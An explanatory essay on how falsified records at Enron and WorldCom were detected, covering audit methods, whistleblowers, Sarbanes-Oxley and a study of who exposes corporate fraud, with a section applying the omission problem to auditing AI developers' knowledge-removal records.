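# How falsified corporate records were uncovered, and what this means for auditing AI developers

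## What falsified records are and what an audit checks

Companies keep records of what they own, owe, sell and test. Outsiders depend on those records because they rarely see the events behind them. A shareholder cannot count the cash in a company's bank accounts, for example, and a car buyer cannot measure a car's exhaust emissions. Many countries therefore require an independent check. An accounting firm audits the annual accounts of listed companies, and a public authority certifies products such as cars before they go on sale. A falsified record is one that somebody has deliberately made untrue, usually to mislead outsiders and their checkers about the company.

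These checks have failed in some very large cases. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported bank balances that did not exist, and the carmaker Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. All three held clean audit opinions or official certificates while their records were false. This was possible partly because of what an audit examines, and partly because of the kind of falsehood in the record.

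### Fabrication and omission

A furniture wholesaler that wants to report higher sales can write an invoice for forty desks that nobody ordered. This is a fabrication, a record of something that did not exist or happen. The wholesaler can also ship forty real desks to a shop, promise in a private letter that the shop may return them all, and keep the letter out of its files. The shipment and its invoice are genuine, but without the letter the sale wrongly looks final. Leaving out the letter, which accountants call a side agreement, is an omission, because the record is missing something that did exist.

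Both count as fraud when somebody does them on purpose. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for use across many countries. In the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which covers fraud, the board lists forged or altered accounting records alongside the intentional omission of events and transactions. The equivalent American text, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, also covers both. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States.)

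False records and missing records pose very different problems for an auditor. The auditor can compare a false invoice with a delivery note or ask the supposed customer about it, but a missing letter leaves no document to check.

Intent separates fraud from error. If a clerk at the wholesaler mislays the letter, the accounts are wrong by the same amount, but nobody has deceived anyone. Auditors look for serious misstatements from either cause, and they do not rule on whether fraud has occurred in law. Fraud is harder to find because the people responsible are trying to hide it. The IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive, and that auditors may struggle to tell fraud from error in matters of judgment, such as accounting estimates. Intent can remain unclear even after a misstatement is exposed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales,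 2009) examined large American cases and found that the companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing, and it could not establish which cases involved deceit and which involved gross negligence or mistakes.

### How an external audit proceeds

In an external audit, an outside firm examines a company's financial statements. In most systems, the company pays the firm. Management prepares the statements and remains responsible for them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor's job is to express an opinion on them.

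By publishing accounts, management makes a set of claims that auditors call assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, sorts them into five categories, and two of these bear directly on falsified records. *Existence or occurrence* is the claim that the assets, debts and transactions in the accounts are real. *Completeness* is the claim that everything that should be in the accounts is in them. A fabrication makes the existence claim false, and an omission makes the completeness claim false. (The other categories concern amounts, ownership and presentation.)

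The audit team begins by assessing risk. It studies the business, considers where the financial statements could be wrong, and discusses how managers might commit and hide fraud. American auditors must presume that revenue carries a fraud risk. The team uses this assessment to decide where to look hardest.

Next the team chooses what to test. It can examine every item in an account, pick out large or suspicious ones, or draw a sample. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives a worked example of sampling. An auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds that these 50 items together overstate the true amount by $3,000. Dividing $3,000 by the fraction sampled (50/1,000) gives a projected overstatement of $60,000 for the whole list. The auditor then compares this projection with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error the account could contain without making the statements as a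 whole materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to their readers.

The auditor traces each sampled entry back to a supporting invoice, contract or delivery note. Auditors also watch staff count stock, redo calculations, question employees and compare figures that should move together. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and original documents above copies. It does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, although they must follow up signs that a document may be false. An auditor can therefore follow the rules and still accept a competent forgery that raises no suspicion.

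In confirmation, the auditor writes directly to a third party, such as a bank, and the third party replies directly, so the auditor does not have to rely on the company's own paperwork. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, in force for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors must obtain evidence about cash held by third parties either through confirmation or by looking directly at the third party's own information. A reply that arrives from an unexpected address, or without the original request attached, may mean that somebody has intercepted or altered the exchange. A blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance itself, may give better evidence than a form that gives the company's figure for the bank to confirm.

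Near the end of an audit, management signs written representations. Under an archived PCAOB standard, these include a statement that there are no unrecorded transactions and no side agreements unknown to the auditor. This is the only step that directly addresses omissions, but it is also the weakest evidence in the file, because the people who sign are the ones who would have hidden anything missing. Signing does make it harder for them to claim later that an omission was an innocent oversight.

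The auditor then issues an opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that, in the auditor's view, the statements are fair in all material respects. It rests on *reasonable assurance*, which the PCAOB defines as high but not absolute assurance. Auditors test only a fraction of the items and rely on judgment, so an audit that follows every rule can still miss material misstatements. The IAASB says audits are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by other employees, because managers can alter the accounting records and override the controls that would catch other employees.

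Standard-setters have been revising these duties. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) cites several high-profile corporate failures that had increased public scrutiny of auditors. The board's revised fraud standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Under it, an audit still provides reasonable assurance, and the company still has primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. In the United States, the accountants' professional body approved its own new fraud standard on 20 August 2026, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*.

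### Why the direction of a test matters

In most of the procedures above, the auditor starts with an entry in the company's record and looks for evidence that it is true. This works well for finding fabricated entries, because checking more entries makes the sample more likely to include one. If ten of the 1,000 entries on a sales list are fabricated, a random sample of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 has about an 89 percent chance. The auditor still has to recognise the fabricated entry.

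Now suppose that the 1,000 entries are all genuine but the company has left ten other transactions off the list. The chance of drawing one of the ten is zero, whether the auditor samples 50 entries or carefully checks all 1,000. The PCAOB states in its sampling rules that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes the omitted items.

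Its examples work in the opposite direction, from other records to the accounts. To look for missing sales, the auditor starts from the shipping documents and checks that each shipment appears in the sales ledger. To look for missing debts, the auditor checks whether each payment the company made after the year ended settled a bill that should already have been in the accounts.

Such a test works only if the records it starts from are complete. If the wholesaler's manager controls both the ledger and the shipping documents, he can remove a sale from both. Evidence held by someone else is safer. A bank, for example, can report a loan that the borrower left out. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors who are confirming cash to consider asking the same bank about loans, guarantees and other dealings with the company. But the auditor has to know about the bank first. Similarly, under the rule on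 side agreements, auditors should consider confirming the terms of certain risky transactions, including undisclosed side agreements where they have "reason to believe that such agreements may exist", so somebody has to become suspicious before that test begins.

### Suspicion, proof and action

The suspicion need not come from the auditor. Concealment comes to light through several detection channels, meaning kinds of person or body:

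- Auditors compare the record with other evidence and can refuse to give a clean opinion.
- Insiders, mostly employees, see the work itself and may know what the record leaves out.
- Journalists gather documents and testimony and can publish them.
- Short sellers are investors who profit if a company's share price falls, so they have a financial reason to look for trouble.
- Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties.
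- Litigants, such as shareholders who sue, can obtain internal papers through the courts.
- Affected outsiders, such as customers or independent testers, may notice that a product does not behave as the record implies.

Saying that any of these "found" a fraud can mean three different things. *First suspicion* means that somebody has a definite reason to doubt the record. *Proof* means evidence strong enough that the company can no longer plausibly deny the falsehood. *Forcing action* means making something happen that the company cannot ignore, such as a withdrawn certificate, a prosecution or a lender calling in its loans. In the wholesaler's case, a driver without proof might wonder why so many desks keep coming back. An accountant might later find the letter that proves the fraud, but only the bank could cut off the credit.

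Credit often goes to the wrong person as a result. Dyck and colleagues read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first drove each exposure. For Enron they named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press had called Sherron Watkins, an Enron insider, the whistleblower. They did not dismiss people who supplied details once a scandal was under way, but they were trying to identify who had started it. They acknowledged that even this was uncertain, because an employee may have secretly tipped off the person who received the credit.

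### The same problem in an AI developer's records

AI developers also keep records that outsiders cannot easily check. The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. A *training run* is one continuous computation that changes those weights. It can be the initial training of a large model, which can last for months, or a small later adjustment, known as fine-tuning, which may take an hour.

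A model trained on a large amount of text may pick up dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. A developer can try to remove specific knowledge by further training or editing the model, a process called *knowledge removal* or unlearning. The *removal record* is the developer's account of the data it used, the runs and steps it carried out, and the tests it used to judge the result. A regulator or an auditor might rely on that record when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

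A developer might leave something out of the record for several reasons. Five failed attempts before a successful one would suggest that the method is unreliable, so the developer might record only the sixth. A team behind schedule might skip a step and describe the procedure as though it had followed the plan. The most serious omission would be a training run after the removal. Fine-tuning the cleaned model to make it better at biology, for example, could bring back some of the dangerous knowledge. Every line of the removal record might still be true of the model before that run, but the developer would be selling a different model.

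An *undisclosed training run* is a run that should be in the record given to an auditor or regulator but is missing from it. It is an omission, whether or not it was intended. An engineer at a company that starts many runs might forget to log one, which would be an error, while deliberately leaving it out would be fraud. The danger from the model would be the same in either case. A record that describes a skipped step as done is a fabrication, and an auditor might catch it by asking for the files from that step. These examples are hypothetical and are not claims that any developer has hidden a run.

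Auditing of AI developers is much newer than financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence such an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. AAL-1, the lowest, corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. An auditor working from a list of runs that the developer supplied has the same problem as the accountant with 1,000 genuine entries, because checking each listed run more carefully will not reveal a missing one. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how a developer allocates its computing power. A completeness test could start from that evidence, since a run missing from the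 list would still have used computing power.

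## 2000–2002: Enron and WorldCom

The stock market valued Enron, a gas and electricity trader in Houston, at about $60 billion in February 2001, according to *Why Enron Went Bust* (McLean, 2001). Enron filed for bankruptcy that December, and WorldCom, an American telephone company, went bankrupt in July 2002. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had given both companies clean audit opinions. Andersen said it had never learned of a side agreement that would have changed its view of one Enron partnership. At WorldCom, managers recorded assets that did not exist, and the company's internal auditors discovered the false entries.

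### How Chewco kept debt off Enron's balance sheet

Enron grew in the 1990s by buying or building expensive assets such as power plants and pipelines. Borrowing the money would have threatened the credit rating its trading business depended on, and issuing new shares would have reduced earnings per share, so Enron preferred to place investments in separate partnerships that borrowed in their own names.

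Accounting rules normally require a company to consolidate any entity it controls, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own. There was an exception for a *special purpose entity*, a company or partnership created for a narrow task. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), by a special committee of Enron's board, lists the exception's two conditions. An independent owner had to control the entity, and that owner had to invest an amount equal to at least 3 percent of its assets and keep the money at risk throughout. Money that somebody had guaranteed against loss did not count towards the 3 percent.

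Chewco, a partnership formed in 1997, failed this test. Its history starts with JEDI, a partnership Enron set up in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS $250 million in cash. Because they shared control, Enron reported its share of JEDI's profits but left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet.

In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a larger partnership, so it agreed to buy CalPERS's stake in JEDI for $383 million. Unless a new independent partner took CalPERS's place, Enron would have to consolidate JEDI. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed to create Chewco as the new partner and manage it himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, a less senior employee who reported to Fastow, became the manager instead.

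Three percent of $383 million is about $11.5 million. Enron and Kopper looked for outside investors to provide it and found none. By the end of the year they had put together this funding:

- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself
- $11.5 million described as equity, meaning owners' money.

Kopper supplied about $125,000 of the equity. The other $11.4 million also came from Barclays, which lent it to two shell companies behind Chewco. The parties worded the documents so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan and Enron could treat it as equity. Powers and colleagues noted that this was not unusual at the time.

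Barclays then asked for security. On 30 December 1997, Kopper and an Enron officer signed a letter agreement that allowed Chewco to put $6.6 million of cash from JEDI into reserve accounts pledged to the bank. Barclays could have kept that cash even if Chewco had lost everything. At most $4.9 million of the supposed equity was therefore at risk, or about 1.3 percent of the total. Chewco did not qualify for the exception, and because JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's, Enron should have consolidated both from the start.

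It finally did so in November 2001, retroactive to 1997. The table shows the effect of this one structure on Enron's accounts, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

Andersen billed Enron $80,000 for reviewing Chewco in 1997. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the firm knew the $11.4 million came from a large financial institution and had accepted it as equity, but did not know about the cash collateral. An Andersen spokesman also told the Los Angeles Times that Enron had withheld vital information (*Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*). If this is true, the letter of 30 December had the same effect as the furniture wholesaler's private letter. The loan papers Andersen saw could all have been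 genuine, but they gave a false picture without the 30 December letter.

Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove Andersen's account. Some Enron employees told them that people had discussed the reserve accounts openly, while others, including the officer who signed the letter, said they did not remember them. Andersen's working papers showed that it knew JEDI had paid Chewco $16.6 million, the sum from which the collateral came, and that it had traced cash payments to JEDI's records. Andersen may have been very close to discovering the source of the collateral. It could have tested the equity without relying on Enron's files by asking Barclays directly what secured its $11.4 million.

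The committee also could not establish whether the failure was deliberate. Enron had a strong reason to meet the 3 percent rule, since the missing money was tiny compared with the debt at stake. But Kopper profited from the arrangement. He and a friend had put in $125,000, and they ended up with more than $10 million when Enron bought Chewco out in 2001.

### The first doubts about Enron

In 1999, with the board's approval, Fastow set up two more partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2. He was now Enron's chief financial officer, and he managed both partnerships while they did business with Enron. They bought assets that Enron wanted to remove from its books, often just before the end of a reporting period. Enron bought back five of the seven assets it had sold them in late 1999.

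LJM2 also helped create entities called the Raptors, which supposedly insured Enron against falls in the value of its investments. Real insurance needs an outside party that can cover the losses. The Raptors would have paid mainly with Enron's own shares, which Enron had given them, so Enron was insuring itself. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for more than 80 percent of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings.

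The board had asked two senior officers to review every LJM deal. Neither set up a procedure for identifying all the deals, and some of the buybacks apparently never reached the reviewers. The approval form had check marks for several safeguards already printed on it.

An early complaint came in March 2000, when Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, went to Jeffrey Skilling, then the company's president. McMahon's notes for the meeting describe negotiating with Fastow, his boss, under pressure to accept deals that he thought were bad for Enron. Skilling remembered a conversation about McMahon's pay. Powers and colleagues found no sign that Skilling acted on the complaint, and neither man told the board. McMahon soon moved to another job in the company.

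The first public doubts concerned a different part of the accounts. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil wrote in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* about how energy traders reported profits on long-term contracts. Their method let a company that signed a ten-year supply contract estimate all the contract's future profits and report their present value immediately. The reported profit depended on the company's own forecasts, and the cash might not arrive for years.

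A friend told Jim Chanos, a short seller in New York who recounts the story in *Anyone Could Have Seen Enron Coming* (2013), about the article. Chanos had seen this accounting method at other companies and distrusted it, so he began reading Enron's published accounts.

Chanos explained his reasoning to Congress in a hearing published as *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2002). Enron was earning about 7 percent a year before tax on the capital invested in it. Chanos estimated that this capital, which came from both lenders and shareholders, cost the company more than that, probably around 9 percent. On those figures Enron was losing about $2 a year in economic terms on every $100 invested, although it was reporting profits. He could see that Enron's returns were too ordinary for such a celebrated business without knowing about any hidden partnership.

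Chanos also noticed that executives were selling their shares, and he found vague references to deals with a senior officer's partnerships, according to *Enron: Uncovering the Uncovered Story*. In November 2000 he took a short position, a bet that the shares would fall. Enron disclosed the LJM partnerships, but Powers and colleagues judged that its descriptions obscured the purpose of the deals and how much Fastow stood to gain. A careful reader could therefore become suspicious but could not work out what had happened. Nobody could have calculated the Barclays collateral from the published accounts.

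In February 2001 Chanos shared his doubts with Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*. Skilling told her that Enron was "not a black box" and that people who raised questions had not studied it in detail. *Is Enron overpriced?* (McLean, 2001) appeared in March and asked how exactly the company made its money. According to Talking Biz News, McLean later told reporters that she had picked up on existing scepticism and would never have believed that Enron could fail within the year.

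Skilling, by then chief executive, resigned unexpectedly on 14 August 2001. Shortly afterwards Sherron Watkins, an accountant in Fastow's group who had once worked for Andersen, sent an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. She questioned the accounting for the Raptors and wrote that she feared Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals." She then identified herself and met Lay for about an hour on 22 August, bringing supporting documents.

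Lay asked Vinson & Elkins, Enron's usual law firm, to investigate the concerns, although Watkins had pointed out that the firm had worked on the transactions. The firm had also drafted the Chewco letter. It agreed with Enron's general counsel not to question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual LJM deals in detail. Its lawyers read documents and interviewed Watkins, eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners. On 15 October they reported that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation, though they warned of "bad cosmetics" and possible lawsuits.

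Powers and colleagues concluded that the limits on the review had largely determined its result. They found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the deals in detail and with accountants' help, and Enron had excluded both steps from the review. They thought Watkins had some facts wrong but was right about several of the main problems. Her warning reached Enron's chairman, its lawyers and its auditor, and none of them made it public.

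### What forced Enron to restate its accounts

The Raptors could work only while Enron's share price held up. During late 2000 and 2001, the shares fell along with the investments the Raptors were supposed to protect. By March 2001 the Raptors were about $500 million short of what they owed Enron, and Enron propped them up with contracts for more than $800 million of its own stock. Losses continued, and Enron closed the Raptors in September. That month Andersen required Enron to correct an error in how it had recorded shares given to them.

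The lawyers' reassuring letter was dated 15 October. The next day, Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings, and Lay told analysts that shareholders' equity would fall by $1.2 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the loss on 17 October, and press attention soon turned to Fastow's partnerships. On 22 October Enron disclosed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, had asked for information about the partnerships. Two days later Fastow went on leave.

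The press reports led Enron's directors to ask Fastow how much he had earned from the partnerships, which their own procedures had required them to do a year earlier. He had received more than $30 million. The reports also led the board to ask for a briefing on Chewco in late October. Enron's accountants and lawyers went through the files and found the papers for the reserve accounts. They took these to Andersen, which agreed that Chewco had never met the 3 percent rule and notified Enron of "possible illegal acts". On 8 November Enron announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

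Weil, Chanos and McLean raised suspicion in public, while McMahon and Watkins did so inside the company. The proof about Chewco had been in Enron's files for almost four years, and staff found it within days once the board told them to look. Failing investments forced the first disclosure, and reporters and the SEC then made it hard for the board to avoid disclosing the rest. It is therefore difficult to name a single detector for Enron, although Dyck and colleagues chose the Texas edition of the *Journal*.

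Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House hearing, said the SEC had conducted no meaningful review of Enron's disclosures from 1997 to 2001.

### Andersen's conflict of interest

Andersen earned about $25 million in audit fees from Enron and even more from consulting, Representative Mary Bono said in her statement for the House hearing. An audit firm with a large consulting business has a reason to avoid offending a client's managers, who can take the consulting elsewhere. Between 1997 and 2001, Andersen also charged Enron $5.7 million, separately from its audit fees, for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions. This created a second conflict, because its auditors then had to give an independent view of some deals the firm had helped to structure.

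Some people at Andersen had doubts about Enron's dealings with LJM. On 5 February 2001 a group of its partners and staff met to discuss the deals, and reportedly decided to suggest that Enron's board set up a special committee to examine whether they were fair. A week later two partners who had reportedly been at that meeting met with Enron's audit committee. According to the minutes, one of them, David Duncan, reported no material weaknesses in the company's controls. None of the directors whom the investigators interviewed could recall hearing about the concerns. Andersen's slides did mention, in one phrase in a list, that related-party deals made it riskier to judge "transaction completeness".

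The evidence does not establish that fees caused the silence. The Congressional Research Service (2002) left open whether the consulting work had compromised Andersen's independence. Andersen (2002) dismissed the Powers investigation as a "self-review" designed to shift blame from Enron's directors. The objection had some merit because one of the three investigators, Herbert Winokur, had been on Enron's board since 1985, though he took no part in the committee's findings about the board. The committee also saw only some of Andersen's papers and could not interview its staff. But Andersen's internal records and the minutes show the contrast between the February meetings, so it does not depend on the committee's opinion of the firm.

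Andersen collapsed because its employees shredded large numbers of Enron documents in the autumn of 2001, as the SEC's inquiry was beginning. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing listed companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court did not rule on whether the Enron audits were sound.

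### How WorldCom turned costs into assets

WorldCom's largest expense was *line costs*, the fees it paid other telephone companies to use their networks. These made up about half of its expenses, according to Channel Futures' *WorldCom Execs Concealed Glut, Investigators Say*. The company had leased more capacity than it needed and had to keep paying for it as business weakened in 2000. That July, an employee suggested in an email that WorldCom could reduce its reported costs by capitalising the unused capacity.

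Capitalising a cost means recording it as an asset and spreading the expense over several years. Companies normally do this for things with lasting use, such as a cable. A monthly fee for using somebody else's cable buys nothing that lasts, so they record it as an expense in the month it falls due.

Recording an expense as an asset can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose a telephone company has revenue of $1,000 million, line costs of $560 million and other expenses of $450 million, so it loses $10 million. If its accountants move $100 million of the line costs into an asset account and write it off over ten years, reported line costs fall to $460 million and the first year's write-off adds $10 million of expense. The company then reports a profit of $80 million, although it has paid out the same amount of cash.

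WorldCom's finance staff made entries of this kind in 2001 and early 2002. Before that, they had reduced reported line costs by drawing down sums set aside for bills that had not yet arrived. According to BTW Media, the SEC stated in its complaint that WorldCom had acknowledged overstating its income by about $9 billion from 1999 to early 2002. That total covers several kinds of false accounting and does not measure investors' losses.

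The capitalised line costs were fabrications in the sense used earlier. WorldCom had made real payments to other companies, but the assets it recorded in its accounts did not exist. An auditor with access to the false entries could therefore catch them with the ordinary test of picking an entry and asking for the document behind it.

### Why internal audit succeeded where Andersen did not

Cynthia Cooper led WorldCom's internal auditors, the employees who checked the company's own operations and controls. In spring 2002, her team was reviewing spending on equipment and other long-term assets when it found large amounts labelled "prepaid capacity". Finance staff gave no satisfactory explanation of the term.

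The team had obtained access to the computerised general ledger, the full record of the company's accounting entries, and used it to trace the amounts back through the accounts to line costs. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she took the matter to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead. When her team asked for documents to support the entries, the company's controller, David Myers, conceded that there were none. On 25 June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded about $3.8 billion of costs as assets.

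Andersen had asked to see the same ledger. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), an inquiry for WorldCom's board, found that the company had repeatedly refused Andersen access and had altered documents before handing them over. Andersen knew in some instances that it was not getting full cooperation on important parts of its work, but it did not tell the audit committee. According to a University of New Mexico case study, the firm told the committee that WorldCom's processes for capitalising assets were effective and that it had no disagreements with management.

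Andersen's method made the refusal more damaging. Beresford and colleagues described an audit that focused on identifying risks and checking whether the company had controls for them, with less testing of the underlying entries. Controls offer little protection when the people who run them are making the false entries. Andersen also looked for unexpected changes in the figures, but WorldCom moved line costs to keep the figures close to what outsiders expected. The steady ratio of costs to revenue therefore reassured the auditors, when in a weakening market it might have worried them.

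Cooper's team had better access than Andersen and knew the business, and she was willing to go over the head of Sullivan, the chief financial officer. She was more at risk of losing her job than an outside auditor, because Sullivan supervised her department. Andersen could have told the audit committee that WorldCom had refused to provide the ledger, or declined to sign the audit opinion, without its staff risking dismissal by WorldCom.

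Until then, however, internal audit had not been a reliable safeguard. The team had spent most of its time on operations and efficiency and left the financial statements largely to Andersen. Nobody had assigned it to look for fraud in line costs. The false entries continued for more than a year before the team found them, after it had widened its work to include financial records and insisted on supporting documents.

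### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about a month after WorldCom's announcement. Several of the act's provisions correspond closely to failures at the two companies.

For auditors, the largest change was the creation of the PCAOB. Previously, the accounting profession had mainly overseen its own audits of listed companies. Firms that did these audits now had to register with the new board, which could inspect their work and punish them. Section 201 of the Act banned firms from selling certain services to companies they audited, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal audit. They could still sell others, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approved in advance.

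The Act also moved supervision of the auditor from the company's managers to an audit committee of independent directors, which must appoint the audit firm and set its pay. The partner in charge must hand over the client after five years. Managers face penalties under section 303 if they mislead or obstruct the auditor, which would apply to altering documents as WorldCom's staff did. Under section 404, managers must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and the auditor of a larger company must give its own opinion on those controls. The Act directed the SEC to require disclosure of important off-balance-sheet arrangements, such as Chewco.

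Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation became punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation had not yet started. Auditors have to keep their working papers for at least seven years.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit committees to give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously, so they can bypass managers such as Sullivan. Section 806 of the act prohibits listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor and may get their jobs back with lost pay. Section 806 covers reports like Watkins's letter to Lay.

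Section 806 does not list journalists among the people an employee can safely report to, even though press coverage had helped force Enron's restatement. The Act also offered whistleblowers no reward, so someone who reported fraud could at best hope to end up no worse off. Companies also continued to pay their own auditors.

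## 2007–2026: Counting who finds corporate fraud

A journalist and a short seller raised early doubts about Enron, while WorldCom's own internal auditors found its false entries. Two cases cannot show who usually uncovers fraud. To find out, Dyck and colleagues studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They presented early results in 2007 and published the study in 2010. The figures below come from their September 2009 version, which covers 216 cases. Of the cases exposed by someone other than management, auditors exposed about a tenth, and no single group exposed as much as a fifth.

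### How the researchers chose their cases

In the United States, shareholders who think a company has misled them can sue it together in a *class action*. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so a serious fraud at a large company is unlikely to come out without one. The researchers started with 2,171 suits. Many class actions have little merit, so they narrowed the list in three steps:

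- They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501.
- They removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million, and suits about misconduct by outsiders such as the banks that sold a company's shares. This left 230.
- They removed 14 suits over optimistic forecasts that the company could not have known were wrong.

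About two-fifths of the remaining 216 cases did not involve errors in the accounts. Most of these involved alleged omissions. Shareholders of the pharmacy chain CVS, for example, complained that it had talked up its expansion without disclosing that a national shortage of pharmacists was holding it back.

### Who exposed the frauds

A research assistant and at least one of the three authors separately judged who had first set off each exposure, and a year later the authors repeated the exercise without looking at the first answers. They credited a newspaper only if its story did not attribute the information to somebody else. Under this rule, Enron counts as a media case.

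In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's managers or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, up to a cap that keeps very large cases such as Enron from dominating the results.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
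|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

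Employees and industry regulators are good at finding fraud partly because they come across evidence in their normal work. A safety engineer may notice misconduct while keeping a plant running, whereas a short seller has to infer it from financial reports and industry trends.

The media's share rises to almost a quarter when cases are weighted by size. The median fine or settlement in cases journalists exposed was about $146 million, compared with $34 million for all 152 cases. A story about a famous company does more for a reporter's career. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* also published ten of the 11 stories that came from daily newspapers, so a fraud at a small or obscure company is much less likely to attract journalists' attention.

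The figure for short sellers is the least certain in the table. The researchers credited them with only five cases based on the news articles alone. But a short seller may prefer to pass information to others quietly, because the company could sue or cut off access. So the researchers also looked at how many shares investors had sold short before each exposure. They credited short sellers with the case if the average over the preceding three months was more than three standard deviations above its level in the year before, a very unusual jump. This added 17 cases, ten of which they had originally credited to the company's own management or board.

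A jump in short selling shows that some investors expected bad news, but they may not have caused the exposure. They may have noticed the same warning signs as the person who exposed the fraud, or heard that an article was coming. The true share could therefore be anywhere between the original 3.5 percent and the adjusted 14.5 percent. In a 2008 working paper, Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou also used SEC enforcement cases to examine whether short sellers detect companies that commit fraud.

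Credit for the other cases also depends on judgment, and the table understates employees' contribution if any of them gave secret tips. The researchers checked their results using only the 112 cases with the clearest evidence, and the proportions changed little. They also found that share prices fell by about 20 percent on average, after allowing for the wider market, in the two days around the exposures they had identified. This suggests that they had usually identified when a fraud came to light, but it does not prove that they had credited the right person.

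The 10.5 percent for auditors excludes fraud that audits prevented, so it is not a success rate for audits. If an auditor rejects a false figure and the company corrects it before publishing its accounts, shareholders have nothing to sue over and the case never enters the study. The study also omits frauds that managers decide not to attempt because the auditor would probably notice. It can compare how frauds became public after a company's internal safeguards failed, but it cannot measure how much fraud any channel prevented.

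### Rewards and retaliation

Most employees who exposed a fraud had little to gain financially. The main exception was fraud against the American government. Under the False Claims Act, a person who provides evidence of such a fraud can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. The government pays for a large part of American healthcare, so employees in that industry had a much better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14 percent of the frauds in all other industries.

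In three settled cases, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The whistleblowers had to wait years for the money and could not be sure of getting any.

The researchers tested two reasons other than rewards why healthcare might differ from other industries. Heavily regulated industries in general did not have more employee whistleblowers. Industries with fewer layers of management did, perhaps because ordinary staff see more of what executives do, but this did not explain the healthcare result. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because the study included only about 20 healthcare cases, judging by its percentages.

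A common objection to rewards is that they encourage baseless accusations. Dyck and colleagues found that weak shareholder suits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, which is only indirect evidence against this objection because they did not count whistleblowers' claims. They still thought the results strong enough to suggest extending rewards to corporate fraud more generally.

Employees who spoke up often suffered for it. More than a third concealed their identity. Among those whose names became public, 82 percent (about 14 of 17) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with much less responsibility. A lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer who exposed accounting problems at Xerox, said Bingham would never get another job in corporate America.

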